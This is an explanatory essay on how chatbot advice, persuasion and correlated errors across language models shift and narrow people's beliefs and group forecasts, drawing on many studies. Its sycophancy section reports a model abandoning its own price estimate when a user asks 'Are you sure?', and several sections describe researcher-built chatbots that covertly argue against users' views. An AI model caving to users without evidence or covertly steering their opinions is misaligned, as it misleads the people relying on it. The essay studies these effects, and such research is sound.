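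Collins thinks people usually err by moving too little towards good advice, since statistical models often predict better than people do. That may be true of predicting exam results, but no model has a track record on existential risk, so nobody can say whether moving halfway towards a model's answer is too much or too little.

One way to test whether people learn from advice is to keep the advice the same and change what they believe about its source. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, had a chatbot argue that immigrants in the US illegally should be eligible for in-state college tuition. It introduced itself to some people as a human and to others as an AI. The label made no detectable difference to how far people's views shifted, which suggests that the arguments were mostly responsible for the shift. A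 source's reputation can still matter when it gives people a reason for distrust. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, an experiment with 2,144 Americans, warning participants that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party made it less persuasive.

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested the effect of good and bad advice by offering people two index funds, one of which was strictly better. When a chatbot promoted the better fund, the share of people choosing it rose by more than 20 percentage points. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share choosing the better one fell by almost 30 points. People who learned only what was true would not have moved toward the worse fund. Users can't work out which view of AI risk is right just by reading more carefully, so bad advice on that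 subject should be at least as hard to resist.

Researchers can isolate the effect of argument by giving some people only a recommendation and others the same recommendation with reasons. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) uses this design for pensions. People divide their savings among eleven products, see an AI's suggested division with or without a short rationale, and can then revise their choice. If those who see the rationale move further toward the AI's suggestion, the reasons account for the difference. The shift that both groups show could come from trust or anchoring, and separating those two takes another experiment.

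### Weight of advice

Psychologists measure the size of the movement with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The person who went from 30% to 20% after reading an estimate of 10% gave the advice a weight of (20 − 30) / (10 − 30), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. The weight doesn't explain why someone changed their estimate.

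Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, asked 69 people on a university course to play city managers. In each round they forecast a quantity such as the number of applications to a grant programme, saw advice, and forecast again. The advice was labelled as coming from an "enterprise AI" run by the city, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. The table gives two summaries of how far their forecasts moved.

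| Adviser | Pooled weight (95% interval) | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 (0.42 to 0.79) | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 (0.36 to 0.70) | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 (0.37 to 0.71) | 0.44 |

The enterprise AI ranks first by one summary and last by the other. The pooled weight differs from the average because it counts a round more heavily when the advice was far from the person's first forecast. If someone moves 20% of the way toward advice that is 10 units away and 70% of the way toward advice that is 100 units away, the average is 45%, but the pooled weight is about 70%. Neither ranking means much, because the intervals overlap heavily and each adviser appeared on different tasks in a fixed order. The researchers also wrote all the advice beforehand, so no real AI system or expert was involved. A safer conclusion is that people moved roughly 40% to 65% of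 the way toward the advice, however it was labelled.

All three pooled weights are higher than the averages, so people moved proportionally further when the advice was far from their own forecast, possibly because they knew their first forecast was a wild guess. The pattern may not hold for views about existential risk, because someone who puts that risk at 70% may hold that view much more firmly than a student holds a guess about grant applications.

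When participants saw both AI sources, they gave a weight of 0.37 to the enterprise AI, 0.28 to the personal AI and 0.35 to their own first forecast. The two AI sources together got 0.65, about as much as participants gave the enterprise AI when they saw only that one. If that holds for chatbots, a second chatbot that gives the same number as the first won't move the user's forecast much further.

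*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, found that experts are also swayed, giving the AI's figure an average weight of 0.51. Its influence was stronger under time pressure, and it swayed people whether it would have improved or worsened their own assessment. The study calls this anchoring, but people who trusted the system and couldn't tell its good advice from its bad would behave the same way.

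### Five people and one answer

Suppose five people put the probability of some AI catastrophe at 1%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 70%. They all ask a model, get the answer 10%, and move their estimates halfway towards it.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before asking | 1% | 5% | 10% | 30% | 70% | 23.2% |
| All five move halfway | 5.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 16.6% |
| Only B, C and D ask | 1% | 7.5% | 10% | 20% | 70% | 21.7% |

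When everyone asks the model, the gap between the lowest and highest estimates falls from 69 points to 34.5. The median stays at 10%, so a survey that reported only the median would not show the change. The mean falls from 23.2% to 16.6% because E has much further to move than A, though A's estimate still rises more than fivefold, from 1% to 5.5%. Whether the group becomes more accurate depends on the true probability.

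If everyone has the same weight of advice, w, the spread shrinks to (1 − w) times its original size, whatever number the model gives. An answer of 40% would have left the five at 20.5%, 22.5%, 25%, 35% and 55%, with the same spread of 34.5 points but a median of 25%. So a group's views can narrow as much around a bad answer as around a good one. The median stayed the same in the first case only because the model's answer happened to match C's original estimate.

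The last row of the table shows why an average weight should be read with caution. If A and E don't ask the model, the standard deviation falls only from 25.4 to 24.9 points, even though B and D move as far as before. Liu and Sinchaisri found that people differ widely in how often they seek advice. In ten rounds of their study, participants had to type a short code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's advice. Twenty of the 69 never saw it, and three saw it every time. Opening a chatbot is easier than that, but people who have already made up their minds about AI risk may see little reason to ask.

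### Answering before or after the model

Weight of advice can be measured only when a person has made a first estimate. Many people who ask a chatbot about AI risk have never put a number on it, so they may adopt the model's figure. An experiment that starts by asking everyone for an estimate may therefore understate a model's influence on people who haven't thought about the question.

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 Americans conflicting documents about chemical contamination in an invented town and asked them to write an essay defending a decision. Some could use GPT-4o in the first third of the time, some in the last third, some throughout and some not at all. The table shows the average essay score, which depends mainly on how many valid arguments the essay contained.

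| Access to the model | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People in a hurry did better if they had the model from the start. Among people given half an hour, those who started without it scored higher, though none of the half-hour differences is statistically significant on its own. The evidence that early access does harm is therefore only suggestive, but the reversal between the hurried and half-hour groups is well supported.

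The result on one-sidedness is more relevant to narrowing. Among people given 30 minutes, those who got the model late made about as many arguments as those who never had it, but their essays were clearly less one-sided. They seem to have used the model to find what they had missed. Essays by people who had the model from the start were also less one-sided, but Zhi and colleagues attribute this to those essays having fewer arguments. People with access throughout also remembered less of the documents than those without a model, which would make it harder for them to notice gaps in the model's account. The experiment supports forming a view before using a model when there is time, but it didn't measure whether the essays became more alike.

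### Writing with suggestions

People also encounter a model's opinions without asking for them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a language-model writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant shifted the opinions in the posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and the opinions the writers gave in a survey afterwards. According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), haste did not explain the result, because people who spent several minutes on their paragraph were also heavily influenced. Most participants didn't notice that the assistant was biased.

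Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, later worked with Sterling Williams-Ceci and others on a larger test. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the topics included the death penalty, standardized testing and whether felons should vote. People's attitudes again moved towards the views the assistant's suggestions favoured. Naaman told Scientific American that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't help.

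The suggestions also had a stronger effect than giving people arguments to read, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. A plausible reason is that people who accept a suggestion are stating the view themselves, and stating a view can change what a person believes. *Reactive Writers* (2026) points to a second possible reason. It found that people writing with AI suggestions stop searching their memory for ideas and start judging and developing the ones on the screen. They may therefore never think of some ideas they would otherwise have had.

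These experiments show what a deliberately slanted assistant can do. Ordinary assistants are not told to take sides on AI policy, but they may still lean consistently one way. Kauk found that models named loss of control as the main route to catastrophe in 88% of answers. If aides in every office type "The most serious risk from advanced AI is" and an assistant finishes the sentence the same way for all of them, many memos may leave out misuse even though no one has argued against it.

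Chatbot summaries can also move a reader's judgement. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that they changed the sentiment of product reviews in 26.5% of cases, and that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a summary than after reading the original review. Buying a product is a much smaller decision than taking a position on AI, but an official who reads a summary of a risk report has no more chance to notice a change of tone than a shopper does.

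### Covert and open argument

The best evidence from ordinary use points to much smaller effects. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service and randomly assigned 3,160 American voters to different versions of it. For eight weeks, one version argued against each user's position on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them ended with one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their position.

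Eight weeks of covert argument moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert argument shifted answers by about 1 percentage point, which could be chance, and the open conversation shifted them by about 21.

The covert version had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage it. This only partly explains why the covert version had a smaller effect than the open conversation. Among people whom the arguments reached, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068, less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The covert mentions were also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared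 with 212 in the open one. Users rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force people into political conversations. This eases the worry that a company could insert opinions on AI regulation into answers about recipes or travel, but it is less reassuring about people who ask a chatbot how dangerous AI is, because they have started the conversation themselves.

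The 0.36 is not a good estimate for that person either, since a chatbot answering a question isn't normally trying to change the user's mind. A smaller test in the same study is a closer match. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave either a favourable or a balanced picture of it. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. A slanted answer to a question about AI might have an effect of roughly that size, though views on social media may be easier or harder to shift than views on AI.

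The effects of open persuasion also fade. In the 2025 experiment on college tuition, Chen and colleagues found a shift of 0.363 points on a five-point scale right after the conversation and 0.206 points five weeks later. More than half of the effect lasted, which is a lot for a conversation of a few minutes, but surveys taken right after a chat will still overstate the lasting change in belief.

Newer models are more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people. On the same tuition question, chatbots raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a human advocate's video. The effects ranged from 18.8 points for Grok 4 to 22.4 for Claude Sonnet 4. In the first experiment, every chatbot agreed to argue the side it was given. Persuasive ability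 therefore doesn't itself favour one view of AI, and campaigns for or against a pause could use it equally easily.

A convincing chatbot may not change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a donation with a chatbot, with another person, or not at all. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donation decisions did not differ between the groups. Similarly, a reader could find a chatbot's case for AI safety impressive and still not donate to the cause or change jobs.

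Persuading people also affects the spread of a group's views differently from showing them a number. Suppose a supporter of some policy is at 4 on a five-point scale and an opponent is at 2. The open conversation in Velez and colleagues' study moved people by 0.49 points on average. If a chatbot argues against each person's position and both move by that amount, they end at 3.51 and 2.49, and the gap between them falls from 2 points to about 1. If it argues for the policy to both and they move by the same amount, they end at 4.49 and 2.49, so the average rises but the gap is still 2 points. A chatbot that made everyone somewhat more worried about AI could therefore change the politics of regulation without making people's views more alike.

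### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, doesn't seem to put people off. Maier and colleagues' participants rated the chatbots as both more sycophantic and more trustworthy than the human advisers.

Models can be sycophantic about numbers as well as opinions. *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026) tested how a price suggested by the user affects the price a model recommends. Both Claude and ChatGPT sensibly gave less weight to less plausible suggestions. But after Claude had committed to its own price, asking "Are you sure?" was often enough to make it switch to the suggested one. A user who says existential risk is 70% and then questions the model's estimate of 10% may get a higher figure without supplying new evidence. This won't always happen. In 2024, Claude Opus kept its estimate at about 34% when a user questioned the inputs.

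In the example of the five people, suppose the model's answer moves halfway from 10% to the user's existing belief. E hears 40% and moves to 55%, while A hears 5.5% and moves to 3.25%. The gap between them is 51.75 points, compared with 34.5 when the model gave everyone the same answer. In general, if the answer moves a share s of the way to each user's belief, the group's spread shrinks to 1 − w(1 − s) times its original size. If the answer matches each user's belief exactly (s = 1), the spread does not shrink.

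Sycophancy pushes users further apart only if the model's answers are more extreme than their own views. If E heard 80% and A heard 0.5%, they would end at 75% and 0.75%, further apart than they began. Agreement can also make users more confident without changing their estimates, through the same double counting as in the lock-in model.

A model can only agree with a view that the user has revealed. People who ask "how likely is it that AI causes a catastrophe?" without saying what they think will probably get something close to the standard answer, while people who state strong views will tend to keep them. Narrowing would then occur mostly among people who haven't made up their minds, and on AI policy that is probably most people.

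### Personalization

Personalization means adapting answers to information about the user, such as past conversations, job or stated preferences. It could keep people's views different by giving them different answers, but it could also make them trust those answers more.

Liu and Sinchaisri's mathematical model shows how the extra trust could arise. Suppose a person starts by giving a third of the weight each to their own judgement, an outside adviser and a personal assistant. If they come to believe that half of the uncertainty in the question concerns their own circumstances, which only the assistant has information about, the assistant's weight rises to 45%, their own rises to 36%, and the adviser's falls to 18%. The weights depend on what the person believes, so they shift even if the assistant has no useful information.

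That belief is reasonable for a question such as whether to retrain because of AI, since the answer depends on the user's age, skills and savings. But a user who has had good personal advice from an assistant may trust it just as much on the probability of human extinction, which doesn't depend on who is asking. If personalization affects only the tone and examples, many people will get the same content and give it more weight, which would narrow their views further. The evidence that familiarity has this effect is weak. In Velez and colleagues' study, covert argument moved people who trusted the chatbot by 0.060 standard deviations and others by 0.021, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

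*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) looked directly for convergence. People talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini and wrote advice about a dilemma. Their advice resembled what their own chatbot had written, and the conversations temporarily shifted their priorities towards more personal values. But the study detected no convergence among people who had used the same chatbot. Perhaps the chatbots adapted to each user, or perhaps everyone moved in a similar direction and stayed about as far apart as before. A modest convergence could also have gone undetected because the dilemma itself strongly shaped what people wrote.

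## What shared advice does to the accuracy of a group

A model's answer can make the people who read it more accurate on average while making the group's combined estimate less accurate. People who disagree often err in opposite directions, so averaging their estimates cancels some of their errors. When advice pulls everyone's estimates in the same direction, less of the error cancels.

The relationship is exact. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, trace it to a 1994 paper by Krogh and Vedelsby. For any set of estimates,

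(group average − truth)² = average of (each estimate − truth)² − average of (each estimate − group average)²

The left side is the crowd's squared error. The first term on the right is the average individual squared error, and the second is the variance of the estimates. The equation is an algebraic identity, so it holds for every group and every question.

Nobody can look up the true probability of an AI catastrophe, so a measurable percentage makes a better example. Suppose the five people from the earlier example estimate what share of a country's firms will report using AI agents next year. They start at 1%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 70%, and each again moves halfway towards a model's answer of 10%.

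| | Crowd's squared error | Average individual squared error | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth is 15%, before advice | 67 | 714 | 647 |
| Truth is 15%, after advice | 3 | 164 | 162 |
| Truth is 40%, before advice | 282 | 929 | 647 |
| Truth is 40%, after advice | 548 | 709 | 162 |

If the truth is 15%, the advice helps both the individuals and the crowd. If it is 40%, the average individual error still falls by about a quarter, but the crowd's error nearly doubles because the person who started at 70% moves to exactly 40% and no longer offsets the low estimates.

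With these numbers, individuals become more accurate on average whenever the truth is below about 57%, but the group becomes more accurate only when the truth is below about 20%. If the truth lies between those figures, a study that measured only individual accuracy would show an improvement and miss the harm to the group.

The identity applies only to averaging. The median of the five estimates stays at 10%, so a group that uses the median becomes neither more nor less accurate in this example. A committee may also learn something that no average captures by arguing about why one member said 70%, but only if that member still says 70%.

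### When everyone weighs the advice sensibly

Shared advice can make a group less accurate even when nobody trusts the model too much. Suppose 100 people typically miss a figure by 20 points, a model typically misses it by 10, and all of these errors are independent. Each person does best by giving the model's answer a weight of 80%, which cuts their typical error from 20 points to about 9. But the average of the 100 assisted estimates would typically miss by about 8 points, compared with about 2 for the average of the unaided estimates, because the assisted estimates all contain the same model error.

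Real people read the same news, so their errors are rarely independent. If any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.2, the unaided average misses by about 9 points and the assisted average by about 8, so the model helps slightly. Shared advice therefore does the most damage to groups whose members know different things, and much less to a group that already gets its views from one newspaper.

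*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) explains why reweighting the forecasts in an average can't fully repair the damage from shared advice. Each forecast mixes information that everyone has with information that only one person has, and any weight given to the forecast applies to both. The working paper *Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds* proposes a method that avoids this problem by also asking people for a forecast before they see the AI's. The method then shifts the average assisted forecast towards or away from the average first forecast. In three laboratory experiments, the adjusted forecast was at least as accurate as the assisted crowd, the unassisted crowd and the AI alone, and often more accurate.

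A simpler method is to keep the AI's answer from the first person who judges a case. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) collected a human judgement and an AI judgement separately, and had a second person break the tie when the two differed. In every dataset they tried, this was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, because people were not good enough at telling correct advice from incorrect. Both methods suit organizations that can make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. They are less useful to someone who asks a chatbot about AI policy because he or she doesn't have a view yet.

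### An experiment with 991 forecasters

In the best-known test with real forecasters, from 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024, *AI-Augmented Predictions*) asked 991 people to forecast six quantities, such as the number of commercial flights in operation on 31 December and the dollar-rouble exchange rate. Some had a GPT-4-Turbo assistant instructed to follow the habits of very good forecasters. Others had the same model instructed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar things had happened before. The control group had a much weaker chatbot that gave no forecasts.

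Both assistants improved individual accuracy, by 24% and 28%. Surprisingly, the deliberately bad assistant improved accuracy at least as much as the good one, although its own forecasts were further from the truth on all six questions (one was 471% too high).

The researchers had expected the group forecasts to become less accurate. They found no consistent effect, but the results depend heavily on one question about the computing power of the Bitcoin network. Many participants seem to have confused this with the price of Bitcoin, and guesses that were far too low dominated the errors. The table shows the errors with and without this question, on a scale where lower is better.

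| Assistant | Individual error, six questions | Group error, six questions | Individual error, five questions | Group error, five questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak chatbot | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Good forecasting habits | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Overconfident | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

Across all six questions, group forecasts were most accurate with the overconfident assistant. Without the Bitcoin question, that assistant reduced individual error by 29% but nearly doubled the group's error, as in the example where the truth was 40%. The good assistant reduced both errors. These results fit the identity well, but they are weak evidence because the researchers dropped the question after seeing the data and only five questions remain. The paper also does not make entirely clear whether "group error" means the error of the median forecast or the median of people's errors,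 and only the first describes a crowd. The researchers tested accuracy and did not directly compare how far apart the forecasts were.

The 24% and 28% figures are also harder to interpret because everyone in the experiment, including the control group, used a chatbot. There seems to be no direct replication. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, an August 2026 survey of the field, still relies on this experiment for the claim that AI assistance improves human forecasts. The survey notes that the experiment does not isolate the reason for the improvement, and adds only a preliminary pilot study as further evidence.

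### How many advisers several models amount to

Someone worried about relying on one model might ask three. The benefit depends on error correlation, the degree to which two forecasters are wrong on the same questions in the same direction.

Suppose n advisers are equally accurate, have no overall lean, and any two of them have an error correlation of r. The squared error of their average is then (1 + (n − 1) r) / n times the squared error of one adviser. With independent advisers it would be 1/n, so the panel is worth

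effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

independent advisers. The table shows how quickly correlation uses up the benefit of asking more.

| Error correlation | 3 advisers | 9 advisers | Unlimited advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), the most direct test so far of whether language models share forecasting errors and pass them on to people. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. An error is the forecast minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The error correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Spiro concludes that the three are in effect "a single oracle with noise" and puts their effective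 number at about 1.3. However, the formula gives 1.2 for three models, and 1.3 only for an unlimited number of them.

### Does a correlation of 0.77 show shared bias?

Two forecasters' errors can be highly correlated even if they share no mistakes. If both state the true probability of every event, their errors are identical, because each error is the same probability minus the same outcome. Their error correlation is therefore 1, although neither has made a mistake. Now suppose that every event has a 50% chance, and that each forecaster independently misses this figure by about 20 points. Their error correlation is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86, which is higher than any that Spiro found. It arises entirely because both forecasts are compared with the same outcomes.

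Spiro compares the models' correlations with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. That range comes from an earlier study, not from individual forecasters answering the same 568 questions, so the comparison is inconclusive.

Other figures in the study suggest that the models did share real mistakes. The average squared error was 0.084 for the Metaculus community and about 0.175 for the models. The community's error includes the part due to luck, so luck can account for at most about 0.084 of the models' error. Subtracting that much leaves a correlation of roughly 0.5 between the models' avoidable mistakes, and subtracting less leaves a higher one. On this estimate, three models are equivalent to at most about 1.5 independent advisers. The calculation is rough, partly because the community may have seen news that the models lacked and some of the outcomes may have been in the models' training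 data.

There is stronger evidence that the models share a bias toward "yes". All three overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and gaps that large over 568 questions are unlikely to be due to luck. Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) had already found the same tendency in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, where the forecasts of twelve models averaged above 50% although the outcomes split almost evenly. Averaging the forecasts of more models does not remove a bias they all share.

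*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner test because it uses simulated worlds, including a version of the game SimCity, to get questions whose true probabilities are known. The researchers pause a city, describe it to a model, ask how likely an event is, and then run the same city forward 1,000 times to see how often the event happens. On events that happened in about 1.5% of runs on average, all 24 models gave forecasts that were too high, averaging between 5% and 30%.

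Some overestimation is inevitable on questions chosen because the event is rare, since a forecaster who can't tell rare events from common ones will give middling probabilities to both. On the SimCity questions about less extreme probabilities, some models tended to overestimate and others to underestimate. The overestimates of rare events may therefore come more from shared ignorance than from a shared belief that disasters are likely. They would still mislead a user who polled several models about an unlikely event, because the average of 24 forecasts that are all too high is also too high. More capable models overestimated less.

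### Have the models' errors reached human forecasts?

In a second study, Spiro tested whether the models had influenced people's forecasts, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved slightly towards those the three models would have given, but they also moved towards the truth. After adjusting for the movement towards the truth, the community's forecasts had moved about 2% of the way towards the models' forecasts (0.023, 95% interval −0.027 to 0.073).

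This is a very weak test. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it observed. It compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones made after 1 February 2023. Few forecasters can have been using a chatbot regularly by then, and the chatbot available was older than the models Spiro tested. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and the site reports a median, which would hardly change if only a minority used chatbots.

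Spiro also found no fall in the variance of community forecasts. But each community forecast summarizes many people's forecasts, so this variance measures how much the summaries differ between questions. People's forecasts on each question could have become more similar without changing it.

The third study compared the topics on which people and models went wrong. Before ChatGPT, human bias across five topics closely matched the models' bias, with a correlation of 0.87. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28. Spiro takes the first figure as a sign that models inherited human biases from their training text. If so, a chatbot tends to confirm mistakes people already make.

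That is plausible, but five topics are too few to show it, and only eight of the later questions were about technology. A random reshuffling test also gave no evidence that the correlation had changed by more than chance. Shared luck is a problem here too, because if several of the 16 earlier technology questions happened to resolve "no" against the odds, people and models would both appear to have overestimated the probability of "yes".

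### Newer models

The three models in Spiro's study were old by the time it appeared, and models have since become better forecasters. In Spiro's data, the human crowd was much more accurate than the models. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) found that leading models seemed to score better than the human crowd, though still worse than a group of experts. The better the advice, the more often a group gains from following it, even if it loses some variety.

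Second, more accurate models appear to share more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. These have fixed answers, so chance events can't affect which answer is correct. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. The rate was higher for pairs of accurate models, even from different companies.

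Random choice is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain part of the result, since two models that both give the right answer would then be counted as sharing an error. This would affect the best models most, because they make the fewest real errors.

Aitchison and colleagues used 113 Metaculus questions to test GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a model they had trained for forecasting. GPT-5, Gemini and Kimi gave very similar probabilities. The best panel of five forecasts had two from their own model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out Grok lowered it by about 1.7 points, although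 Grok was only the third most accurate model on its own.

So a second model can help if it differs enough from the first, but brand names are a poor guide to how different two models are. The sizes of these effects are uncertain, because Aitchison and colleagues chose the best panel using the same 113 questions on which they scored it. They also gave every model the same research notes, which probably made the forecasts more alike than if each model had done its own search.

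*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) also found that three different models became more accurate after reviewing each other's forecasts, while three copies of one model did not. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that panels selected for variety gave fewer wrong majority answers than other equally capable panels on all ten of its benchmarks. But most of the gains it lists were about one question in a hundred or less, and the largest was about four in a hundred.

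### What agreement between models tells a user

Most users ask two or three chatbots and feel reassured if the answers match. The classic argument for trusting such agreement is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. Under the theorem, the majority of a group of advisers becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, provided that they judge independently and each is right more than half the time.

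*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) points out that disagreement also becomes almost certain as a panel grows. Among 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet at least two advisers dissent about 61% of the time. If each adviser is right less than 80% of the time, a large enough panel will be visibly split more often than its majority is correct. A user who sees two of twenty models disagree with the rest therefore has no reason to conclude that the question is wide open.

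Under independence, only the margin of the vote matters. If p is each adviser's chance of being right on a yes-or-no question with both answers equally likely beforehand, the chance that the majority is right is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^margin)

With p at 0.7, an 8 to 6 vote gives 84.5%, exactly the same as two advisers who agree.

When models' errors are correlated, unanimous agreement among them is much weaker evidence that they are right. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies judge whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, the answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time,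 and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time.

When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Kohli calculates that nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Two judges who are each right 68% of the time, which is typical of these models, would be right 90% of the time when they agree, if their errors are independent and divide evenly between the two wrong answers. Unanimity among the nine models was therefore about as reliable as agreement between two independent ones. Unanimity was still useful, since the panel was right only 63.1% of the time when any model dissented.

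Choosing models from different companies only slightly reduced the correlation between their errors, from an average of about 0.44 for pairs from the same company to 0.39. The most similar pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings, because two-thirds of the sentence pairs drew moderate or high disagreement among people. If models apply a stricter idea of contradiction than most people do, they will all differ from the majority on the same pairs. Kohli estimates that panels of people would have an effective number about twice as high, but that estimate is probably too high because it treats people as interchangeable and scores them against their own majority.

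The same pattern appears in a more practical subject, law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model chose the right answer. A user who read the minority's reasons might have found that answer, though it is hard to tell which model is right without already knowing the law.

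People seem to make slightly more accurate predictions with a small panel of AI advisers than with one. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants with three advisers predicted people's incomes correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 71% for those with one. Five advisers were not reliably better than one. Participants also became more confident after most kinds of advice, whatever the size of the panel.

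This applies only to questions that have a right answer. If nine models all answer that governments should not pause AI development, their answer can't be scored for accuracy, because it depends partly on how much risk people are willing to accept. Sasahara and colleagues warn that treating such an issue as settled can hide legitimate disagreement from users.

### When a better shared system leaves everyone worse off

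*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that shared advice can also hurt people who never combine their estimates, if they are competing for the same things. In its model, two firms each want to hire one person. They choose in random order, and each takes the best remaining candidate according to either its own private ranking or a shared algorithm's ranking. The algorithm's ranking is more accurate than either firm's.

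To see what can go wrong, suppose one candidate is outstanding and many others are ordinary. Each firm's own ranking puts the outstanding candidate first half the time, independently of the other firm's ranking. The algorithm puts that candidate first 60% of the time and second 12%. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate.

| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the algorithm |
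|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 37.5% | 35% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 45% | 36% |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both firms adopt it and end up with 36% each, compared with 37.5% if neither had used it. When they share a ranking, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice instead of using a separate ranking of its own. If the algorithm misjudges the outstanding candidate, both firms usually miss out on that person.

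Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen for any level of human accuracy if two conditions hold. First, when two equally good, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice in either ranking must be worth more on average than its second choice. Second, a firm choosing second must do better when the firm ahead of it used a less accurate ranking. This can happen even when the algorithm works as well as promised and nothing unusual occurs.

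The theorem shows that such an algorithm exists, not that most algorithms have this effect. If the algorithm in the example ranked the outstanding candidate first 80% of the time, both firms would gain from sharing it. The loss in the example is also small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there, but it does not settle the question for other models of monoculture.

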